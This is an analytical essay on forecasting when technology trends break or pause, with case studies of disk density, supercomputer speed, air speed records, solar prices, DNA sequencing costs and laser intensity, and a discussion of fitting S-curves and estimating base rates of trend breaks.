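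Floods in Thailand in 2011 closed factories that made many of the world's hard disks and their components. Prices jumped, then fell more slowly than they had before the floods. The floods can explain the break in the price trend, but not why storage density was still growing slowly ten years later. By 2020 only three companies made hard disks. Weaker competition may have reduced the incentive to invest in higher density, although slow progress could also have driven companies out of the business.

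The slowdown is expensive for anyone who keeps data for a long time. Suppose an archive pays £10 to store a terabyte for the first year, and the yearly cost then falls in proportion to the rise in density. If density grows 40% a year, storing the terabyte forever costs £35 in total. If density grows 10% a year, the total is £110.

Forecasters were slow to adjust, much like the electricity forecasters at NERC. They lowered their forecast growth rates from 40% to 30% when actual growth was 10% or less. The later IEEE roadmap puts the 100 TB drive in 2037, twelve years later than the consortium forecast in 2014. AnandTech's *Seagate's Roadmap* reports that Seagate plans to reach 10 TB per platter by 2030, which would allow a 100 TB drive with ten platters seven years before the IEEE's date. However, Seagate has an interest in persuading customers that disks have a future, and its past forecasts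 for HAMR are a reason for caution.

HAMR has improved the prospects for hard-drive density, but nobody yet knows whether it will restore the earlier growth rate. Under the IEEE roadmap, density would rise from 2 terabits per square inch in 2025 to 10 in 2037, or 14% a year, which would still be too slow for the slowdown to count as a pause rather than a break.

### Supercomputer performance

Since 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked the 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations. It measures speed in floating-point operations (basic calculations) per second. A teraflop/s is a trillion operations per second, a petaflop/s is a thousand teraflop/s, and an exaflop/s is a thousand petaflop/s.

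The 500 machines on the first TOP500 list had a combined speed of 1.17 teraflop/s (Simon, *Exponential Technologies*, 2025). By June 2013, the total for the list was 223 petaflop/s (The Register, *Top500*, 2013), after growing by an average of 84% a year for twenty years.

The fastest supercomputers became a thousand times faster between 1986 and 1997, and again between 1997 and 2008. TOP500's founders expected similar progress to continue. In *The TOP500 Project*, Meuer (2008) projected the next thousandfold increase, to 1 exaflop/s, for 2019, but put two question marks by the date. No machine on the list reached that speed until 2022. The Register predicted in June 2013 that the combined speed of all 500 machines would reach 1 exaflop/s in about two years, but it took five.

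The Register published its prediction just as growth in the sum was slowing. The sum rose by only 23% over the next year, to 274 petaflop/s. Later lists give the following rates:

| Period | Combined speed at start | Combined speed at end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993–June 2013 | 1.17 teraflop/s | 223 petaflop/s | 84% |
| June 2013–November 2020 | 223 petaflop/s | 2.43 exaflop/s | 38% |
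| November 2020–June 2026 | 2.43 exaflop/s | 18.74 exaflop/s | 44% |

Half of 84% is 42%, so the slowdown from 2013 to 2020 only just counts as a break. Growth since then has been slightly above 42%. Growth for the slowest machine on the list slowed earlier, from 90% a year between 1994 and 2008 to about 55% afterwards, according to eWeek. The later rate is more than half the earlier one, but over eleven years it would increase performance only about a hundredfold, compared with about a thousandfold at the earlier rate.

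Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, looked for the cause of the slowdown by separating the speed of each processor chip from the number of chips in a machine, excluding machines with graphics chips or other special processors. Speed per chip grew by 45% a year throughout, because extra cores made up for stalled clock speeds. The number of chips per machine grew by 29% a year until 2008 and by only 7% a year after that. Multiplying the factors gives 1.45 × 1.29 = 1.87 before 2008 and 1.45 × 1.07 = 1.55 afterwards, close to the growth they observed on the list. Most of the slowdown therefore came from slower growth in the number of chips per machine.

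Four years later, Strohmaier blamed the end of Dennard scaling. The Next Platform (2019) reports his argument that the companies that own many of the slower machines care most about value for money, so they bought less once processors stopped improving as they had expected. Government laboratories, which own most of the largest machines, saved up for an extra year or two to buy bigger ones. This kept the combined speed on trend until 2013, when the laboratories could no longer delay purchases in this way.

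This explains why the two curves bent five years apart, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2015 analysis, which found no slowdown in speed per chip. The end of Dennard scaling could still have contributed through electricity use. Once power per chip no longer stayed constant as performance rose, larger machines needed more power, and some computing centres ran out of it. The largest machine's consumption rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 in 2017 (Feldman, 2017, *TOP500 Meanderings*), and LineShine uses 42.

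Cost would probably have slowed the trend eventually anyway. At 29% growth a year, the number of chips per machine rises almost 13-fold in a decade, and few buyers can expand their budgets that fast. The financial crisis is a weaker explanation, since the slowdown lasted long after it. The supercomputer trend therefore broke partly because the clock-speed trend did and partly because costs rose, so the two breaks are not independent evidence about how often trends fail.

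In *Highlights* (2014), TOP500's organisers noted a "noticeable slowdown" in the growth of the list's total performance, one year after it began and six years after the performance of the slowest machine on the list fell below its trend. By November 2020, they were describing a "flattening performance growth curve" (TOP500, 2020). Shah's *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (2024) reports that Strohmaier said not to expect a 10-exaflop/s machine by 2030.

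The combined speed of the Top500 supercomputers was 19.57 exaflop/s in November 2026, only 4.4% more than in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The list had 27 new machines, compared with an average of about 190 per list until 2012. The list's organisers say that the technology has not slowed and that AI companies are buying up the hardware, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Most of these companies' data centres are not on the list. If the organisers are right, the combined speed no longer measures how much computing power the world is adding. Six months of slow growth is also too short to count as a break in the trend.

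### Known limits and unknown dates

Dennard and his colleagues identified the leakage problem in the same 1974 paper that set out the benefits of shrinking transistors. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* quotes their warning that leakage in a transistor that is nearly off "does not scale as desired". Clock speeds then rose for another thirty years. Dennard knew about the problem but still planned for further progress, and in 1995 he co-wrote a paper with guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004.

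Engineers can calculate how far an engine is from its Carnot efficiency, but the 1974 warning included no clock speed or date at which progress would end. Intel was still designing a 7 GHz chip in 2003. The break in clock speed therefore counts as unexpected, even though its cause was already known.

In the late 1990s, some disk engineers estimated that heat would make data unstable at about 40 gigabits per square inch. Manufacturers then changed the materials and the direction of magnetisation, and by 2014 density was around twenty times the estimated limit. The physics behind the estimate was sound, but it assumed the older design. Predictions of the end of Moore's law have often been premature too.

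A known limit can therefore make an eventual break likely without making it likely soon. Suppose an engineer in 1974 was certain, correctly, that leakage would stop clock speeds from rising at some point in the next fifty years, but thought every year equally likely. The chance of a break in the first five years would have been 10%. If the trend was still going after thirty years, the chance of a break in the next five would have risen to 25%.

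| Trend | Length | Forecast | Cause | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed, about 30% a year | 25 years, 1979–2004 | AnandTech, around 2000: 8–10 GHz by 2005; Intel, 2003: at least 7 GHz in 2004, against 3.8 GHz in the event | Leakage current, which kept engineers from lowering the voltage | The limit in 1974, but not the date |
| Hard disk density, about 44% a year | About 50 years from 1956 | Kryder and Kim, 2009: about 40% a year to 2020, against roughly 10% or less from 2014 | Unstable magnetic grains and the delay of HAMR, perhaps with weaker competition | The limit, but early estimates put it far too low |
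| Combined speed of the TOP500, 84% a year | 20 years, 1993–2013 | The Register, 2013: 1 exaflop/s in about two years, against five in the event | Fewer added chips, probably because of power and cost, and partly the end of Dennard scaling | Not by The Register, though the slowest machines had already slowed |

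## Did the trend end, or did it pause or pass to another technology?

Clock speed stalled in 2004 while transistor counts kept rising. Even with a single measure, it can be hard to tell whether a trend has ended when one technology replaces another. The measure may keep improving after the old technology reaches its limit, or it may stall for years until a successor arrives.

### Stacked S-curves and guideposts

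Each technology tends to follow its own S-curve, which flattens as engineers approach the limits of its design. If a better design is ready by then, progress continues with that one. Several successive S-curves can look like one long exponential.

Suppose each new technology raises performance tenfold over ten years and then stops improving. If each successor takes over as soon as the last one stops, performance grows 1,000-fold in thirty years, or 26% a year. If the third technology arrives ten years late, the same growth takes forty years. A line through the first and last points would still show growth of 19% a year, although performance did not improve between years 20 and 30.

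Devendra Sahal offered an explanation of this pattern in his 1981 book *Patterns of Technological Innovation*. He called the basic design that engineers keep refining a technological guidepost, because it acts as "a sign charting the course of future innovation activity", as TheoryHub's entry on the term puts it. In AI Impacts' summary, a few essential features stay fixed while engineers make many improvements. Progress stops when they reach the best possible version of the design, and restarts with a new guidepost.

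The idea is easier to apply in hindsight, since nobody can be sure a design has reached its best version until people have tried and failed to improve it. A flat stretch can have other causes. AI Impacts suggests that cheaper fuel could have reduced the incentive to build efficient tractors, and notes that several of its series stopped improving during the Second World War, when research priorities changed.

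A successor technology may exist long before it sets a record. Inventors demonstrated arc lamps around 1800, but according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* (2020), the early ones do not seem to have been brighter than burning magnesium. By the mid-1930s, mercury arc lamps were the brightest artificial sources AI Impacts could find. Someone tracking only record brightness would have missed more than a century of work on arc lamps.

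### Air speed

The official air speed record rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 km/h in 1939, all with propellers. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and jets took over after the war. By 1965 the record was about 3,330 km/h, an average growth of about 8% a year since 1906. The SR-71, an American spy plane, raised the record by 6% in 1976, and it has not changed since.

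In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander counts three or four generations of technology in this series, each of which improved until it reached its limit. He blames the stall on a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop the next generation, and thinks a smart economist could have predicted the stall.

A faster technology existed, but it had no customers. The X-15, an American rocket plane, reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967, though its flights did not count towards the official record because a bomber had to carry it into the air. Missiles and spy satellites took over much of the work for which air forces had wanted very fast aircraft, and airlines found that flying at even twice the speed of sound cost too much. The stall therefore resembles the nuclear case more than the clock-speed case, even though each type of engine also had a physical limit.

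### Solar module prices

The price of solar panels fell by roughly 10% a year for decades, then stalled at around $4 per watt of capacity from about 2003 to 2008 because of a shortage of purified silicon. Solar manufacturers had relied partly on leftover silicon from the chip industry, and subsidies in Germany and elsewhere raised demand faster than suppliers could build new purification plants. The price of purified silicon rose more than tenfold, to over $400 a kilogram in 2008.

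New plants then opened, silicon became cheap again, and modules cost less than $1 per watt by 2012. If the price had fallen by 10% every year from 2003, it would have been about $1.55 in 2012, so the pause left no lasting gap. A pause can also end without prices catching up. If solar prices had only resumed falling at their old rate, they would have stayed about five years behind the earlier trend.

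The same technology was in use before and after the pause, so stacked S-curves do not explain this case. During the shortage, investors backed companies making thin-film panels, which use little or no silicon and looked likely to replace standard panels. Cheap silicon later ruined many of these companies, including Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011.

### The cost of sequencing DNA

Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. That is a 190,000-fold fall, or a halving every 14 months. A cost that halved every two years, in line with Moore's law, would have fallen about 1,000-fold. (DataHub puts this at 100-fold, but ten halvings make 1,024.)

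The figures come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which tracks costs at the sequencing centres it funds. Until October 2007 they reflect Sanger sequencing, an older method that reads DNA in stretches of 500 to 600 bases (letters). From January 2008 they reflect newer machines, most of which read much shorter stretches but huge numbers of them at once. The cost of sequencing a genome fell from about $3 million to $750,000 within the year.

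The two sets of figures are not quite comparable. Short stretches of DNA are harder to piece together, so NHGRI assumed that centres had to read each part of the genome 30 times with the machines that produce the shortest stretches, compared with six times for Sanger sequencing. For a genome of 3 billion bases, that meant reading 90 billion bases instead of 18 billion, so each base had to cost a fifth as much to read for the cost per genome to be the same. But NHGRI also assumed for the later figures that scientists already had a reference genome, which makes piecing the genome together easier.

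Progress then slowed. From the start of 2012 to the spring of 2015, the cost stayed between roughly $4,000 and $8,000, before dropping to about $1,400 that summer. This flat stretch was too short to be a break by itself, but whether the trend has broken since 2012 depends on which earlier period is the baseline. Costs fell by about 60% a year from 2001 to the start of 2012 and by only 23% a year from then until 2022, so by that comparison the trend broke. However, before the new machines arrived, costs had been falling by only 35% a year, and 23% is more than half of that. Someone who uses that earlier period as the baseline would say that the new machines caused a one-time drop in cost and that the trend never broke.

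The cost may have kept falling after NHGRI's figures end. DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs* reports that Illumina, the leading maker of sequencing machines, reached $200 per genome a year later. But this is weak evidence of a further fall, because a manufacturer's price may not include the labour, equipment and overheads in NHGRI's figures.

### Record light intensity

Light intensity is the power that light delivers to a given area. For most of history, the most intense light available was focused sunlight, which lenses can't make more intense than it is at the sun's surface. During the Manhattan Project, scientists surrounded high explosives with argon gas, which the shock heated to around 25,000 kelvin, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 kelvin for earlier lamps and explosives. AI Impacts calculates that this step equaled about 1,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

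The record then stood for 17 years, until the first laser in 1960. Earlier sources had become more intense mainly by becoming hotter. Lasers instead produce highly organised light, which engineers can squeeze into very short pulses and focus on a tiny spot. According to AI Impacts, lasers raised the record by a factor of about ten billion in 16 years.

A ten-billion-fold increase in 16 years is a doubling about every six months. AI Impacts' study of light intensity gives an average doubling time of four months for the first 15 years, which would be a more than ten-trillion-fold increase. The difference shows how rough the data are. One researcher estimated many of the intensities from indirect information, and no one else checked those inferences.

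After 1976, the record did not change for 19 years. AI Impacts does not give a cause, but the standard explanation among laser physicists is that pulses had become so intense that they damaged the material amplifying them. In 1985 Donna Strickland and Gérard Mourou got around this by stretching each pulse out in time, amplifying it while it was too weak to damage the material, and then compressing it again. Even so, AI Impacts' record did not rise again until 1995, ten years later.

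By 2008, the record was about sixteen orders of magnitude above the argon flash. If ten of those came between 1960 and 1976, about six came after 1995, which is growth of around 190% a year, compared with about 320% a year before 1976. The later rate is more than half the earlier one, so the 19 flat years can reasonably count as a pause.

But progress slowed again, with intensity growing only about 13% a year from 2008 to 2021. *Power record falls as laser emits 300 TW* (2008) describes an American laser with an intensity of 2 × 10²² watts per square centimetre. A South Korean laboratory passed 10²³ in 2021, about ten times a record the University of Michigan set in 2004, according to *Ti:Sapphire Laser Breaks Record for Pulse Intensity*. AI Impacts' count of plateaus does not include this second slowdown, because its data on light end around 2010.

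There may already be a successor. Optics and Photonics News' *Intensity Hike Might Bust the Vacuum* reports on physicists who showed in 2026 that carefully shaped pulses might raise the intensity of the most powerful lasers by many orders of magnitude. The method has not yet set an intensity record.

### Does something always fill the gap?

In August 2025, the researcher Lizka Vaintrob argued in *Lizka's Quick takes*, her thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people who extrapolate curves without knowing their causes have done better than they seem to deserve. She describes a common argument in which some people point to a rising curve and others reply that whatever is driving it has a limit. The sceptics are often right about the limit, she says, but then a "surprise new thing" takes over and the quantity that people cared about keeps rising.

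When others objected, Vaintrob clarified that she did not expect growth to stay exactly exponential. She argued that analysts who focus on known drivers often overestimate the obstacles, and should give some weight to the trend simply continuing. She suggested that known drivers usually depend on broader forces, such as incentives, which can also lead to replacements that nobody has yet imagined. She also quoted the researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that obstacles are more concrete and obvious than alternatives.

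A commenter called titotal raised the objection about flat stretches, asking why each new development should arrive at exactly the right moment. Titotal pointed out that a series of S-curves "says nothing about how long the flat bits in between will be". Another commenter, Eli Rose, asked which reference class of trends Vaintrob's rule had worked well for, and how well. He gave Spain's GDP as a trend that would have misled a forecaster in 2009.

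Gregory Lewis, also replying in Vaintrob's thread, agreed that nearly everything is an S-curve in the end. A population of 1,000 people growing by 0.9% a year would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe after 20,000 years. But he argued that it is extremely hard to identify the turning point in advance. He leaned weakly towards expecting trends to bend soon, with many exceptions, and thought that knowing the mechanism usually gives much better evidence. Vaintrob later quoted his comment and said it put some of her points better than she had, so they disagree less than their opening positions suggest.

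DNA sequencing in 2008 fits Vaintrob's argument best, because new machines took over from Sanger sequencing without a gap. Light intensity fits it only over a long period, because the new method didn't beat the record until 19 years after the old one had stopped improving it. The solar trend resumed without a new technology. An analyst who studied the silicon shortage and asked when the new plants would open could have predicted both the pause and its end. This supports studying the drivers of a trend, provided the analyst also considers how an obstacle might go away.

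Air speed counts against her argument, since it grew for sixty years and then hardly at all for the next sixty. It also supports titotal's objection. The flat stretches lasted about three years for sequencing, five for solar modules, and 17 and 19 for light, while the one for air speed has not ended. A forecaster could not have predicted from the shape of the earlier growth how long a flat stretch would last.

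Incentives may explain some of the difference in how long the gaps lasted. Many buyers wanted cheap solar panels and cheap sequencing, and the gaps in those trends were short. Few people wanted record-breaking aircraft, and AI Impacts found little interest in peak light intensity for its own sake when argon flashes and lasers appeared. Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, said the physics needed for a laser was available by perhaps 1930. This suggests forecasters should ask who would pay for a successor, as well as whether one is possible. But these four series were picked to illustrate different kinds of pause, so they cannot establish a rule.

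Lewis's warning holds up well. After three years of slow progress in sequencing, someone could have declared the trend over in the spring of 2015 and been proved wrong within months. A laser physicist who gave up on higher intensities in 1985 would have seemed right for ten years before being proved wrong. In 1976, someone could have made the opposite mistake by taking the new air speed record, which turned out to be the last, as a sign of continued progress.

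### How to record a pause

Whether a pause counts as a break depends on how far ahead we are forecasting. Suppose a quantity grows by 20% a year, stops growing for ten years, and then resumes growing at 20%. A five-year forecast made at the start of the pause would predict a 2.5-fold increase, but there would be no increase at all, so the pause would count as a break. A fifty-year forecast made at the same time would predict a 9,100-fold increase. The quantity would actually grow 1,470-fold, which still averages 16% a year, so the pause would not count as a break over that period.

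If the old rate returns, a pause generally cuts average growth to less than about half the old rate only when it lasts more than half of the forecast period. The fifty-year forecaster may still care about the delay, because everything after the pause happens ten years late.

A reference class should therefore not simply label each case as broken or unbroken. It should record when the slow stretch began, how long it lasted and what growth was like before and after, so that forecasters can apply their own time horizon:

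| Series | Earlier rate | Slow stretch | What ended it | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air speed record | 8% a year | Since 1965 | Nothing so far | None yet |
| Solar module price | Falling 10% a year | About 2003–2008 | New silicon plants | Faster than before |
| Cost per genome | Falling 60% a year, or 35% before 2008 | 2012–2015 | Probably newer machines | Falling 25% a year to 2022 |
| Light intensity | 320% a year | 1976–1995 | Stretching and compressing pulses | 190% a year to 2008, then about 13% |

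It is not yet clear whether the air speed trend has ended or only paused. It has stalled for sixty years, but a new aircraft could still restart it, just as lasers ended the 17 flat years after the argon flash.

The record should also specify whether the trend belongs to a technology or to a measure of performance. On Alexander's count, at least three generations of aircraft technology reached their limits, but the speed record stalled only once. A forecaster should count every generation that reached its limits when asking whether a particular design will keep improving, but only the cases where no successor arrived in time to continue the trend when asking whether the measure will. The second count gives a much lower base rate from the same history.

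## Can the end of a trend be seen in the curve itself?

If a trend ends by flattening into an S-curve, a forecaster can try to estimate its ceiling by fitting an S-curve to the data so far. This requires no knowledge of engineering or markets, but it works poorly for most of the trend's life because the early part of an S-curve contains very little information about where the curve will flatten.

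### The logistic equation

The logistic curve follows from one equation:

dy/dt = r y (1 − y/K)

Here y is the quantity, t is time, dy/dt is the speed at which y changes, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate at the start, when y is tiny compared with K. The term in brackets is the fraction of the ceiling still unused, and it slows growth as y rises. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate at any moment, r(1 − y/K).

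When a trend has reached 5% of its ceiling, its growth is still 95% of the starting value. A trend that began at 40% a year would be growing at 37.7%. If each yearly reading has a typical error of 5%, the growth measured between two readings will typically be wrong by about 10 percentage points, more than enough to hide a drop of 2.3 points.

On a logistic curve, growth falls to half its starting rate when y reaches half the ceiling, which is where the trend breaks in the sense used here. This is also the turning point, after which the yearly gain shrinks. If growth starts at 40% a year, y takes almost nine years to rise from 5% of the ceiling to half of it.

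### Two ceilings that fit the same data

Suppose an index starts at 1 and initially grows by 40% a year. The table shows its path under two ceilings, one a hundred times higher than the other.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.35 | 5.38 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 28.1 | 28.9 | 3% |
| 15 | 135 | 155 | 13% |
| 20 | 456 | 830 | 45% |
| 30 | 960 | 19,500 | 95% |

A forecaster in year 10 doesn't know the exact growth rate either, and changing it slightly brings the curves even closer. If the index with the lower ceiling starts at 40.2% growth instead of 40%, the largest gap in the first ten years shrinks to 1.3%. With 5% errors in each reading, both curves fit about equally well, but by year 30 one is twenty times as high as the other.

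More accurate data would help only if the trend follows a logistic curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes another kind of S-curve, which grows exactly exponentially up to half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Before the halfway point, even unlimited, error-free data would be consistent with any ceiling more than twice the current level. The slowdown is also abrupt. Growth of 40% a year would fall to half that rate about 20 months after it began to slow. The sudden stall in processor clock speed looks more like this than like a logistic curve.

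Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would reveal its value. The ceiling of a true logistic curve, K, is identifiable in principle, since three perfect readings would determine it. With noisy readings, the early data mostly determine the growth rate, r, and the later data mostly determine K. Sandberg and colleagues cite a study of a similar growth model in which this switch happened as the curve passed its turning point.

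### How much of the curve is enough?

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Modis reports on some 35,000 S-curves that he and Alain Debecker fitted to simulated data. When the data covered at least half the range up to the ceiling and each point was accurate to within 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling was below 20%, with 90% confidence. His later essay gives 95% confidence for much the same rule.

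That accuracy is useful, but it comes late. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has already fallen by half, so a forecaster who waits for this much data will learn the ceiling at about the time the trend breaks.

Other simulations give similar results. In a simple demonstration from 2020, a computer repeatedly fitted an S-curve to noisy points from a known S-curve, adding more points each time. The fit was still wrong with over 40 points, well into the steep middle of the curve, and became correct only once the points began to level off.

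In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly uncertainty about the ceiling shrinks. They simulated epidemics with a final size of 20,000 cases and fitted them with a slightly more flexible version of the logistic curve. After 20 time steps, when the epidemic had reached less than 1% of its final size, the typical 95% interval for the ceiling ran from about 12,800 to 992,000. The upper end of the interval fell below ten times the lower end only after 50 to 60 steps, near or past the peak in new cases.

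By step 90 the intervals were typically less than one case wide, yet they contained the true ceiling in only 42% to 87% of runs, depending on the noise. Misses that small hardly matter for a finished epidemic, but they show that a narrow interval can be unreliable. For real data from San Francisco's 1918 influenza epidemic, the researchers used the epidemic's known size, not the curve, to restrict the ceiling in advance to between 28,310 and 30,000 cases.

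Early fits can also be wrong in a consistent direction. After fitting at least 15,000 curves to historical data, Modis wrote in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits tend to put the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. For a logistic curve, these are the same mistake, because the turning point is at half the ceiling.

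In Karami's simulations, early estimates were too high instead. The typical estimate after 20 steps was about 967,000 cases, 48 times the true figure, probably because the search had reached the highest value the researchers allowed. An early estimate of the ceiling may therefore depend more on the fitting program's settings than on the trend.

### Forecasts that called the end too early

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy countries on energy, produced the best-documented series of forecasts that levelled off too early. In 2000 it expected the world to have 18 GW of solar capacity by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. The world had more than 700 GW by then, about 40 times as much.

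The later outlooks repeated the error from higher starting points. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, charted the projections back to 2002, according to pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020). Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains that the IEA updated its starting point every year to match actual installations, then assumed that yearly installations would stay at about that level. The 2018 outlook even projected a decline, to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). By 2024 the world was installing more than 500 GW a year.

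Each outlook assumed that yearly installations would stay constant, which would make total capacity grow in a straight line. This put the turning point at roughly the outlook's own publication date, much as a badly fitted S-curve does. If installations actually grow by 30% a year, the forecast for installations in the fifth year is too low by a factor of 3.7.

The IEA could reply that its outlooks are scenarios of what would follow from particular government policies, not predictions. This is a fair defence of any single outlook, but a weaker one of two decades of errors in the same direction. The agency's market forecasts, which are predictions, have also needed large corrections. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021) reports that the IEA raised its forecast of wind and solar growth in 2021 by nearly 40% within a year, partly because the pandemic had done less damage than the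 agency had expected.

A review of every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar were mostly far too low, pv magazine reports. General incompetence therefore doesn't explain the solar errors well. Total demand changes slowly, so a forecaster who assumes little change will not be far wrong. Commercial forecasters made the same mistake with solar. In 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected installations to top out at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024, but the industry installed about 135 GW in 2020, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

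Population forecasters have done something similar with falling birth rates. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander shows United Nations projections for several countries in which the decline slows soon after each projection begins, although the actual rate kept falling. South Korea's rate fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, so a 2015 forecast that it would level off immediately would have been 72% too high eight years later. Alexander notes that South Korea's decline may have ended in 2025, in which case a forecast of an immediate end, repeated every year, would eventually have been correct. His other examples are solar power and an S-curve that a Wharton team fitted to AI capabilities in early 2026.

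Announcements of the end of Moore's law are hard to judge because some referred to transistor counts and others to speed or cost. Predictions of peak oil are easier to test because they usually give a year in which world production will start to fall. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues collected later predictions and found repeated claims that the peak was imminent, while production kept rising. The forecasters had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect a limit, since oil in the ground is finite.

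Sandberg and colleagues also describe a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that used a logistic model to predict a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times as high. New waves and variants had changed the conditions under which the first wave was slowing.

Exponential forecasts can also be wrong. The electricity, nuclear and hard disk forecasters described earlier expected growth to continue after it had slowed. Sandberg and Alexander were both looking for failed predictions of a levelling-off, so their examples cannot show how often such predictions are premature.

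### When the ceiling is known

Hubbert's forecast for the United States was much more accurate than his forecast for the world. He predicted in 1956 that US oil production would peak around 1970, and it did. It then mostly declined for almost four decades. He took the ceiling from estimates of how much oil the country could ever produce, not from the production curve. An estimate of 150 billion barrels implied a peak around 1965, and 200 billion implied a peak around 1970.

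Hubbert's ceiling also failed eventually, when companies learned to extract oil from shale and US production passed its 1970 record in 2018. His forecast was good for the technology he knew about, but a later technology raised the ceiling, as with the stacked S-curves in the previous section.

His two dates also show that a forecaster can be quite wrong about a ceiling and still get the timing roughly right. On a logistic curve, doubling the ceiling delays the turning point by only about one doubling time. In the example of the two indexes, a ceiling 100 times higher delays it by less than 14 years. Someone who knew from engineering or economics that the ceiling was between 1,000 and 2,000 could date the turning point to within about two years, even when the data alone could not distinguish a ceiling of 1,000 from one of 100,000.

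Some ceilings are known from the start. A new variant of a virus, for example, cannot cause more than 100% of cases. Plus magazine shows that if two variants each grow or shrink exponentially, the share of cases caused by the one with the higher growth rate follows a logistic curve. K is 100%, and r is the difference between the two growth rates. Suppose the new variant causes 5% of cases, which is one for every 19 caused by the old variant, and this ratio doubles every week. The new variant will cause half of all cases after a little over four weeks and 95% after about eight and a half.

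This calculation needs only early data, but it forecasts the variant's share of cases and gives no ceiling for the total number. Similarly, a forecaster may be able to predict how quickly a new kind of disk drive will replace an old one without knowing how much data either will eventually hold. Even for shares, the ceiling can be lower than 100% if some buyers have a reason to keep the old product.

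Modis's forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, although he had tried to correct for the tendency to set ceilings too low. Critics called this a failure. Modis replied that the error was within the range he would have expected at 95% confidence. He was right, but that range is wide for anyone who has to act on the forecast.

### What a fitted curve can contribute

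Fitting a logistic curve can rule out some nearby ceilings. In the earlier example, the index reaches about 29 after ten years. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 50 can match the first and last readings, but then it is a third too high in year 5, which errors of 5% could not plausibly explain. So if growth has shown no sign of slowing, a logistic ceiling is probably well above the current level. This conclusion depends on growth slowing gradually, so it does not rule out a stop as sudden as the one in clock speed.

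A fit can also help show that a slowdown has begun. NECSI's *Predicting system dynamics* recommends refitting the curve as new data arrive and watching its estimated growth rate, turning point and ceiling. If these stop changing, the turning point has probably passed. For fits made before then, Modis suggests fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the fit with the highest ceiling, usually the one that relies most on recent points. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate as a lower bound on the ceiling, unless there is reason to think that growth slows sharply from the beginning. Karami's results are a reason to check first whether the estimate is just a limit set on the range of values searched.

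The choice of curve may matter little for short forecasts. In the example, forecasts made in year 10 for year 15 differ by 13% between the two ceilings. Someone who needs only a five-year forecast and has good reason to think the ceiling is at least 1,000 could use a plain exponential and accept that error.

To estimate when a trend that has not yet slowed will end, a forecaster needs to understand its mechanism. Modis says that an S-curve is appropriate when something multiplies and competes for a limited resource, so the forecaster should be able to say what is multiplying and what will run out. In a simple epidemic model, infections multiply and people without immunity run out. If each infected person would infect three others in a population with no immunity, new infections start to decline once about two-thirds of people have been infected, because each case then leads to fewer than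 one new case. If each would infect only two, the decline starts at half. Early in an epidemic, nobody knows precisely how many others each person would infect, but the uncertainty is far smaller than a hundredfold.

For a technology, the limited resource might be electricity, money or the number of atoms in an insulating layer. To predict when a trend will break, a forecaster has to express that limit in the same units as the trend and allow for engineers finding a way around it. In the 1990s, disk engineers estimated the limit in the trend's units, as a maximum density, but manufacturers then found a way around it.

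## How often have trends broken, and how far can the count be trusted?

AI Impacts' collection of plateaus provides a first estimate of how often trends break. Its eleven series contain 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years.

AI Impacts does not calculate a yearly rate from these figures, which cover 23 periods of 20 years, or 460 years of progress. Progress stopped 18 times in those years, a rate of about 3.9% a year. If the rate is constant, a trend has an 18% chance of stopping within five years and a 32% chance within ten.

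The dates that AI Impacts gives for each series add up to 24 periods and 466 years, one period more than its stated total, but the rate is the same. By those dates, the series spent 376 of 842 years (45%) on a plateau. Two-thirds of the plateaus lasted more than ten years, and progress resumed after at least 14 of the 18. A few plateaus were still going when the data ended, so the average length of 21 years is too low.

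### How the rate changes with the counting rules

| Change to the count | Stops | Years of progress | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 466 | 3.9% |
| Leave out periods of progress that had not ended | 18 | 357 | 5.0% |
| Treat the five-year plateaus as progress | 14 | 486 | 2.9% |
| Leave out the years 1939–1945 | 14 | 437 | 3.2% |
| Add 30 similar trends that never stopped | 18 | 1,737 | 1.0% |

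In six of the series, progress was still under way when the data ended. Statisticians call these unfinished periods censored, because their full length is unknown. Record bridge spans, for example, had been growing again for 38 years by 2020. The 4% rate correctly includes the 109 years in these six periods. Leaving them out gives 5%, which is too high. Treating the average period of 20 years as a trend's full lifetime gives the same overestimate.

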